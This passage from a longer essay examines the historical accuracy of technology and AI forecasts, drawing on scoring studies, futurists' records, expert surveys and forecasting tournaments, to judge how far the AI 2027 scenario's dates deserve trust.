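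The **Brier score** measures how costly such overconfidence is. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If Kahn and Wiener gave each prediction 90% and 45% came true, their score is

0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45

Someone who knew nothing and gave every prediction 50% would have scored 0.25.

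### Whether something will happen and when

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) also scored dates. It counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the 2013 study's success rates as 38 to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones.

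By the same rule, AI 2027's forecast of a superhuman coder would count as a success if one appeared between about August 2026 and October 2027. Its forecast of superintelligence would still count as a success if superintelligence arrived as late as October 2028.

Fye and colleagues found that events predicted by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were better at predicting when events would happen. The year in AI 2027's title came from Kokotajlo's judgement, before there was any forecasting model of the timeline. On this evidence, his judgement is a better guide to whether superintelligence will arrive than to when.

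They also found that events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later. This seems to contradict the argument that AI 2027 must err on the early side because an event can be late by more than it can be early. However, an event that still hasn't happened has no date to compare with the forecast, so the comparison probably leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts.

Open Philanthropy then commissioned a larger study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). It extracted 769 forecasts about technology, population, the economy, energy and the environment from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Mullins's team could determine the outcomes of only 435. Of these, 152 (35%) succeeded by the same 30% rule. The success rate was 37% for technology, 41% for population and 18% for the economy.

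Success varied more between forecasting methods:

| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert judgement | 61 | 16% |

Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from one document, a 1964 study by RAND. Half of the quantitative forecasts were United Nations projections of urban and rural population, which changes slowly. The differences in the table may therefore mostly reflect how hard each document's questions were, rather than how bad experts are at forecasting.

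Forecasts more than 20 years ahead did no worse than those ten years ahead (36% and 34%). The scoring rule may explain this, because it gives a 30-year forecast an 18-year window and a ten-year forecast only a six-year one.

### A high score for military technology

Kott and Perconti got a much better result. They collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions, each marking only the subjects they knew. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) reports an accuracy of "76% or better", depending on the definition.

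The accuracy scores depend heavily on what counted as a correct prediction. A technology counted if a finished system had passed its tests in any advanced country, or if someone was selling it or using it experimentally, even if no army had adopted it. For example, most of the scientists gave full marks to a prediction that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, although crews still operate nearly all tanks. The scientists could also give partial credit, and Kott and Perconti had removed the vaguest predictions beforehand.

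Kott and Perconti made the test harder to pass by changing predictions that a technology was possible if research went well into flat statements that it would be available. They also published their results in 2018, so some predictions marked wrong still had two years to come true.

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes opposite pressures, including the planning fallacy, a "can-do" culture, and managers who exaggerate to win funding. Both accounts can be right, because a weapon can exist by the predicted date and still cost more and do less than its backers promised.

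One of the five sources, a 1991 novel by Ralph Peters, supplied 12 of the predictions. Kott and Perconti call some of its technologies uncannily accurate and suggest that Peters's job as an Army intelligence officer may explain this. As with Wells and the atomic bomb, the novelist's knowledge seems to have mattered more than the fact that he was writing fiction.

### A dispute about futurists

These studies mostly cover forecasts from official reports and specialists. People who compare AI 2027 to science fiction are usually thinking of individuals with a grand vision of the future, and two writers have reached opposite conclusions about how accurate such people's forecasts have been.

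Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, took the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted people who were famous for something other than being right. The research firm Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored the predictions it found. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead, with a last column that treats every ambiguous case and near miss as wrong:

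| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's score | Strictest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read books, and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. He also predicted, wrongly, that ground vehicles would increasingly hover a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky judged Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. On the predictions Arb considered difficult, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong.

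The blogger Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found a much worse record. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting that machine intelligence will soon transform humanity, got 4 out of 59 right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the others made too few checkable predictions for Luu to score. Kurzweil's supporters say 86% of his predictions were right.

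Karnofsky and Luu partly disagree because they studied different people. Luu accepts that, even on a stricter reading, Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein did significantly better than the futurists he studied. But a reader of Karnofsky's post suspected that the choice of novelists was biased too, because writers whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous may never have become classics.

Arb and Luu also treat vague predictions differently. Arb counted two vague passages as right, one suggesting that computers "may well" foster human creativity and another saying that the effects of pollution would become more apparent. Luu wouldn't score either, because nothing could prove the first wrong and the second only says that an existing trend will continue. He is also strict about predictions with several parts. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit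 cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because only the book-sized computers had arrived.

Karnofsky leaves near misses out of the calculation, while Luu counts them as wrong. Even the strictest treatment of them lowers the writers' scores by only 3 to 10 percentage points, as the table shows.

Averaging the ratings can make a bigger difference. In one project, volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). About 12% of the votes were "true", but Luu calculated that only 3 predictions, or 3%, had an average closest to "true". He fairly objects to counting votes because volunteers could skip predictions, but his own method is harsh. A prediction that seven people call true and three call weakly false averages 1.9, so it counts only as "weakly true".

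### One prediction scored both ways

In 1949 Heinlein wrote, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." A reader of Karnofsky's post thought this was obviously right. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and put a person in orbit in 1961, both well within fifty years.

Arb had marked the prediction wrong because it took Heinlein to mean mass space travel. In the surrounding passage, an elderly aunt has moved to the Moon and wants her family to visit. By 1999 only a few hundred people had been to space, and none had settled there. When the reader found the passage in his own copy, he agreed that it supported Arb's interpretation, though he thought Heinlein could still have defended the literal one.

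Arb's interpretation is better because it fits what Heinlein was describing. But the scorers needed the rest of the page to see this, and anyone who scores hundreds of predictions from short extracts will get some wrong. The same reader found that Arb had mistakenly marked as right a prediction that a continent-wide "electronic brain" would control all aircraft. Arb changed it to ambiguous, though the reader wanted it marked wrong.

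### Why the studies teach less than they seem to

Muehlhauser reviewed this research in 2019 to find out how far Open Philanthropy could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much from them.

Many forecasts are too imprecise to score. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Even a precise forecast can count as a failure or a success depending on the scoring rule. A 1972 forecast was that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level that year was about 370, so the forecast was wrong, but it reached 380 about five years later, which counts as a success under the 30% rule.

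Few forecasters state probabilities. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they gave each prediction a 50% chance and badly if they gave each one 90%. Without the probabilities, nobody can tell which is true.

There is usually no baseline either. A forecaster can get a perfect score by predicting only obvious things, so a success rate means little unless we know how well an ordinary informed person would have done. One study that Kott and Perconti describe comes closer than most to providing a baseline. In 1981, researchers predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen and nine would not, and 30 years later 13 of the 18 predictions were correct. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time. Nobody can make even this rough comparison for Asimov, because nobody asked his contemporaries about the same predictions.

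The samples aren't representative. Open Philanthropy chose the documents for Mullins, and her team could check only 57% of the forecasts it considered specific enough to assess. The forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since Open Philanthropy found that even the most prominent studies seem to have had no plan for checking the results.

The best-designed research, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, avoids most of these problems but mainly covers politics and economics over a few months or years. People often cite it as proof that expert forecasts are no better than chance after five years. Muehlhauser checked the figures and found that accuracy fell towards chance, but by less than he had expected.

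AI 2027 will be easier to score than almost any forecast in these studies because it gives dates and numbers, its authors published probability ranges for when a superhuman coder would arrive, and other forecasters answered the same question. But it will add only one case to the record, whether or not it proves accurate.

### Which record applies to AI 2027

Judging AI 2027 by the record of past forecasts requires deciding which of them it resembles. Every forecast belongs to many groups of similar forecasts, each with its own success rate, and no rule determines which group is the right one. Philosophers call this the **reference-class problem**. For example, a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the class of smokers, who die younger than average, and to the class of marathon runners, who live longer. Very few people belong to both, so the class that fits him best has the least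 data.

AI 2027 belongs to at least four classes:

| Reference class | Closest measured record | Success rate | Main difference from AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology forecasts | Mullins, forecasts of ten years or more | 37% | AI 2027 looks less than three years ahead |
| Computing trends | Albright, computing and communication | About 80% | The predictions said what would exist by 2000 and gave no earlier dates |
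| Predictions of imminent transformation | Luu's scoring of Kurzweil | 7% | It is one man's list, and many items on it are minor |
| Scenarios with dated steps | Mullins, games and scenarios | 30% | The rate is for single forecasts, and a scenario contains many |

The last figure would be lower for a complete scenario, because all four of AI 2027's milestones would have to arrive on time.

How much evidence AI 2027 needs depends on which of these starting points is used. At 80%, the forecast is likely to be right before anyone examines its arguments. At 37%, reaching even odds requires evidence that is 1.7 times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong. At 7%, it requires evidence that is 13 times as likely. People who argue about the scenario's details may therefore disagree mainly about which reference class to start from.

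Karnofsky thinks forecasts of advanced AI deserve more trust than Asimov's, because the forecasters have spent thousands of hours on them, stated probabilities and practised judging their own confidence. Luu objects that a stated probability is only as reliable as the forecaster's understanding of the subject. One reader of Karnofsky's post replied that the proper comparison was with reports by think tanks and consultants, which he expected to be less accurate than the novelists' predictions because their writers want to look respectable. Another thought AI that does science by itself was so much wilder than anything Asimov predicted that the comparison with him was of little use.

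Different parts of the scenario are better compared with different classes of past forecasts. Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends trends in computing, the kind of forecast that did best in Albright's study, and many of its predictions have held up. The takeoff is a prediction that a technology will start to accelerate its own progress, and Kurzweil's record is a closer comparison for that. Past forecasts of AI itself are a closer match for both parts.

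### The argument that AI is an exception

The main reason for setting this record aside is that AI can do research. Electricity and computers made researchers more productive, but people still had to come up with the ideas and run the experiments. If AI takes over that work, the number of human researchers no longer limits the pace of progress, and we can learn little about that pace from forecasts of technologies that couldn't improve themselves.

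The objection is that enthusiasts have claimed an exception many times before, often for much the same reason. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler wrote that "technology feeds on itself" and that progress would therefore keep accelerating. According to Luu, Toffler tended to choose trends that were about to stop. One was the speed of travel, and the record for powered aircraft had stopped rising three years before the book came out. In 1998 Dixon thought the old economics was dead and that high growth could continue indefinitely without inflation.

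Kurzweil made the fullest case that better technology speeds up the invention of still better technology, so that growth becomes faster than exponential. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. Luu found that the actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil had rounded up his starting figure and then assumed the rise would accelerate.

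Toffler and Kurzweil were right that technology helps to create technology. Engineers use computers to design better computers, for example. But the effect was too weak to produce the acceleration they expected. Their failures show that a forecaster has to measure the strength of a feedback loop as well as show that it exists. AI 2027 couldn't measure it in April 2025, so at the time its claim deserved much the same suspicion as Kurzweil's.

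AI 2027 is in a better position than Toffler or Kurzweil because METR's assessment of Anthropic has since provided a measurement. As an illustration, if this result was four times as likely with a fast takeoff coming as without one, someone who had put the chance of a fast takeoff at 7% should raise it to 23%, and someone who had put it at 37% should raise it to 70%. A factor of four may be too high, because research that is about to run into a bottleneck could show the same speed-up.

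## How past forecasts of AI have fared

People have been forecasting AI for about seventy years, and their record is a better comparison for AI 2027 than predictions about hovering cars or unmanned tanks. The most famous early forecasts were decades too optimistic, but in the 2020s AI's abilities grew faster than most forecasters expected.

### Early optimists and a sceptic

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell published *Heuristic Problem Solving*, an article based on a talk Simon gave in November 1957. They had recently helped write a program that proved theorems in logic. They predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it. They also predicted that, in the same ten years, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take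 the form of computer programs or statements about them.

Simon and Newell's chess and theorem predictions are the easiest to check. Both came true, but only after nearly four decades, about four times as long as they expected. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had defeated mathematicians since the 1930s. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.

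Simon's next forecast was much broader. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work a man can do. In 1985 no machine could do the work of a nurse or a cleaner.

In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. This is the most quoted prediction of the period, but it may not be genuine, because Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him. In his 1967 book *Computation*, he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, which was also wrong, as it remained unsolved more than fifty years later.

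These researchers had seen computers quickly learn to do logic and algebra, which educated people find difficult. They assumed that seeing, walking and understanding a story would soon follow, but these turned out to be much harder. They also had no long-run measurements of AI's progress to extrapolate, so their dates were guesses based on a few impressive programs.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared claims of progress in AI to climbing a tree and reporting progress towards the Moon. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for RAND, he argued that early successes in games, translation and problem-solving had given way to stagnation. He mentioned that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten a chess program that Newell and Simon had worked on. Two years later, Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a chess program from MIT. He replied that he had described the programs of 1965 and had never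 said that computers couldn't improve.

That was a fair defence on chess, but *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) made a larger claim. Dreyfus argued that people understand the world through their bodies, their skills and their sense of what matters in a situation, and that nobody can write all this down as rules. He was largely right about rule-based programs, which disappointed their makers for decades. In the 1992 edition he considered neural networks, which learn from examples, but doubted they would generalise as people do without a human-like body and human needs. Language models now translate and hold conversations without either. Rutherford made a similar mistake about atomic energy when he took good evidence against one method as evidence against others.

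### Always about twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, looked for patterns in a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The dates varied widely, but over a third of the predictors put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were writing. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to make the work seem urgent but too far away for anyone to check soon.

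Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like past predictions that had already failed. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, found that the comparison between experts and non-experts came from a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, but people still cite the comparison as proof that expertise is useless for predicting AI. AI Impacts' own analysis found that researchers working specifically on human-level AI tended to name earlier dates than other AI researchers. They may know more about it, or people who expect it soon may be more likely to work on it.

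The error doesn't affect the finding about 15 to 25 years, but the database is a biased sample, because someone who thinks human-level AI is two centuries away has little reason to say so publicly.

### Self-driving cars

By August 2012 Google's self-driving cars had covered 300,000 miles, with a person ready to take over. The next month Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to ride in them within five years. In 2016 Ford announced a car with no steering wheel or pedals for 2021, and Lyft's president expected most of the company's rides to be in autonomous cars by then. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

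All these dates passed without the promised cars. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024. But Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, three years after Brin's deadline. By spring 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. Tesla started a small service in Austin that June, with an employee in each car.

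Brin's forecast came true late and only in some places, while forecasts that self-driving cars would replace human drivers almost everywhere still haven't come true. A car that handles 99% of situations makes a good demonstration but can't carry passengers without a human driver. The remaining 1% took many years because it consists of a great many rare situations and a mistake in any of them can kill someone.

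This problem is milder for AI that writes research code, because a company can test the code and throw away the failures. It can therefore use an unreliable AI long before it could use an unreliable car. But AI 2027's superhuman coder has to do *all* the coding, and the last few tasks could take much longer to automate than the trend suggests.

### What AI researchers expected

Surveys avoid some of the bias in collections of famous predictions, because they include researchers who would never have volunteered a date. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts ran a larger survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Respondents in 2023 put the 50% date at 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022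 survey.

The wording of the question matters at least as much as the year. AI Impacts also asked when AI could do every *occupation*, rather than every *task*, better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the 2023 answer for occupations was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, and adds that they may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field.

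The published dates also depend on how analysts process the survey answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives a few pairs of years and probabilities. An analyst must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgement, so a date like 2047 is a rough summary of very mixed opinions.

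Questions about specific abilities are more useful because some of them now have answers. In the 2016 survey, 352 researchers forecast 32 milestones. Alexander checked their forecasts about six years later, shortly after ChatGPT came out, in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. He judged that they had got the overall pace "just right", though they had been too optimistic about some milestones and too pessimistic about others.

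Their successors' forecasts for mathematics were much worse. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Simon and Newell had made the opposite error in 1958, when they allowed only ten years for AI to find an important new theorem, a much easier goal.

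### Forecasting tournaments

AI researchers may be poor forecasters. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this by comparing domain experts with **superforecasters**, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on world politics. The 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers scored the 38 questions that had answers by 2025.

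These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

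The experts' average was 24.6%, and the superforecasters' was 9.7%. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, were further off.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. Since they had been too pessimistic about AI, this suggests that their errors came from what they believed about each technology rather than from a general habit of caution.

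Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. This supports AI 2027's use of trend lines for 2025 and 2026. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so its success is weaker evidence for relying on trends in a period when progress might suddenly speed up.

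The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), regularly surveys several hundred experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less, and another quarter gave 81% or more. The experts were much closer than the AI Impacts respondents, but their median probability for the end of 2027 was only about 10%. Todd, a LEAP forecaster himself, had given 7%. He says he thought AI might do well on difficult problems with known answers and still lack new ideas.

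Other forecasts of AI's abilities have run out even faster:

| Forecast | When made | Forecast value | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | August 2025 | 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Median LEAP expert, score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Late 2025 | 33% at the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Median LEAP expert, 80% time horizon | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |

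Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel. He had also expected AI to reach 97% in 2030, so AI was more than three years ahead of his forecast. The coding forecast comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Its result looks more dramatic than it was. The test then had only 15 problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one each, but three different problems between them. AI as a whole had therefore gained only two.

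The time-horizon forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and Anthropic's Mythos model nearly reached it before the survey closed. The experts' median date for AGI is still 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and the superforecasters' is 2047. AGI here must outperform a strong human professional at nearly all desk work, at no more than five times the cost. That is a much higher bar than any benchmark, so errors in benchmark forecasts don't show that 2050 is wrong. But the experts' record on shorter questions is no reason to trust that date either, because the institute found almost no correlation in its 2022 tournament between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks.

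Forecasters also underestimated how soon AI would compete with them. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, recall that Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, which proved much more accurate. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard for AI". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in that being true. De Neufville (2026), who had doubted a year earlier that language models were suited to forecasting, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by July 2026 AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on ForecastBench. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*,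 likewise found no significant difference between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots, though four of the professionals beat every individual bot.

### People who expected fast progress

People who already believed in rapid AI progress made a different pattern of errors. At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's progress in a survey by AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

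| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

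These forecasters were almost exactly right about two of the benchmarks and too low on two others. Like AI 2027, they forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, where scores stalled at around 80%. Some had argued, sensibly, that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve, or that companies would work especially hard on such a popular test.

The participants' overall accuracy is some evidence that AI was improving quickly, but not for every belief that tends to accompany that view. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.

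The heads of AI companies have mostly predicted progress too early. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025, and might be writing essentially all of it by about March 2026. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* concluded in autumn 2025 that the 90% prediction had not come true. Even at Anthropic, AI's share of approved code was only a little over 80% in May 2026. Amodei was still right that AI's share would grow, and it came most of the way to 90% within a year of his deadline.

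AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, counts four of five settled forecasts as misses, including Amodei's. The other misses are Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The one success is the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal. The site chooses the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its 20% success rate isn't representative of AI forecasts in general.

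When company leaders say that something will happen in six months, Todd suggests expecting it in six to 18. This rule fits recent years well, but it would have helped little with Musk's robotaxis, and leaders who are raising money have a reason to name early dates whatever the evidence shows.

Anthropic's largest forecast is still open. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. A Redwood Research author put the chance of this at about 6% and proposed judging the forecast a failure if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly cannot do almost all AI research without human help.

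The author expected a much slower pace because METR's trend pointed to an 80% time horizon of three hours at the end of 2026. AI reached that in May. A sceptic who extended the trend carefully therefore also underestimated the pace of progress, although three hours is still far from what powerful AI would need.

### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo's best credential as a forecaster is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In its introduction to AI 2027, Astral Codex Ten wrote of that scenario, "He got it all right", then immediately listed exceptions.

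*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) scored 35 of its predictions:

| Year predicted | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

In total, 19 of the 35 predictions were right, or 54%. The share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected when each year of the story builds on the last. On the scale Arb used for the science-fiction writers, where 2 means right and 0 means wrong, Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 and Asimov 0.82. But Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, while Kokotajlo was predicting at most three years ahead.

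The scoring took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The scorer changed several marks after hearing from Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, who didn't check or endorse all of them. Other readers would have marked some predictions differently. The scorer considered the claim that hype would fade in 2024 one of the worst, while a commenter thought it "completely on the money". The scorer praised the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, but Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, told Kokotajlo that companies had trained some.

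In that interview, Kokotajlo and Collier went through the scenario. Kokotajlo had expected chatbots to earn enough by 2023 to cover their training costs. He had also expected companies to stop relying on size alone and to have models work longer before answering, with several copies checking each other. This is close to how today's agents work. He predicted a struggle between the United States and China over chips, but he expected it in 2024 and it began in 2022. He expected useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026, and correctly predicted that AI would not yet have raised GDP growth.

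His largest miss was predicting that AI would flood politics with propaganda and censorship until liberals and conservatives were using separate versions of the internet. He now says he was probably wrong about this, though he thinks the true effect is hard to measure. He also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but the shortage got worse. And he thought companies would produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead.

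Kokotajlo was asked whether he underestimates how long physical things take. He said no, and pointed out that he had predicted there would be no self-driving cars. This is a weak defence, since driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities by then, but it does show that he wasn't optimistic about every technology.

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario has an impressive record, but we know about it because it turned out well. Suppose 50 people had written scenarios this detailed in 2021, and each had a 5% chance of doing this well by luck. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, and that scenario is the one we would now be reading. We don't know how many rival scenarios there were. Luck is an unlikely explanation for so many specific hits, but Kokotajlo himself says he got "kind of lucky" with the exact years.

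AI 2027 is a better test of Kokotajlo's skill because people singled it out before they knew the result. AI Futures Project first put progress at 65% of the scenario's pace and later at about 75%, which is good but less striking than the reputation of his 2021 scenario. The 2021 scenario is good evidence that he understands how companies turn language models into products. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when AI does the research, because it stops in 2026, before any takeoff.

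### Abilities and economic effects

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, but cautious forecasts of its effect on the economy have done better. Todd and most other LEAP forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Hinton's remark about radiologists was partly right about what AI would be able to do but wrong about the effect on jobs. Software became very good at reading some kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also talk to patients and doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the result.

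Revenue is the main exception. The 421 forecasters' estimate for 2025 was about half the real figure. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. *How did Leopold do* (2026), a March review of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts, called $100 billion by mid-2026 his clearest miss, because the best figure was then $60 billion. If the companies' revenues are counted together, he was right almost to the month. However, revenue measures what customers will pay for AI, and it can grow quickly for years while remaining small compared with the whole economy.

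Use of AI at work also grew somewhat faster than expected. Most LEAP forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. That is less than 50% above the forecast, whereas AI's FrontierMath score was already about three times Todd's forecast months before the target date.

Forecasts that depend on particular deals or governments have done worst in at least one collection. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions and counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. In its analysis of predictions made up to 2024, which counts partial successes as half, it scored 75% on industry and 63% on research but only 38% on investment and on geopolitics. Investment and geopolitics had only four predictions each, so the gap could easily be chance. Most of the misses were about timing.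 For example, it predicted in 2018 that chips would become an explicit part of the American trade war with China within a year, but this didn't happen until 2022.

Given how past forecasts have fared, AI 2027's forecasts of AI's abilities deserve more trust than its dates for robot factories and treaties.

### Which way the next error will go

Most of the recent errors on benchmarks have the same cause, which is that language models improved faster from 2024 onwards than they had before. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Because one wrong assumption about the trend can cause errors on many benchmarks, these errors are not enough reason to conclude that forecasts of AI are now always too slow, or to move every date earlier.

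One wrong input can make a forecast badly wrong. Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy forecast AI from growth in computing power and spending and from improvements in algorithms. In a passage quoted by a commenter on AI Futures Project's grading, Alexander writes that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold improvement and a 243-fold one. Her low figure came mainly from one paper about image recognition. If a forecaster today assumes 200% and progress falls back to 30%, the error will be just as large in the other direction.

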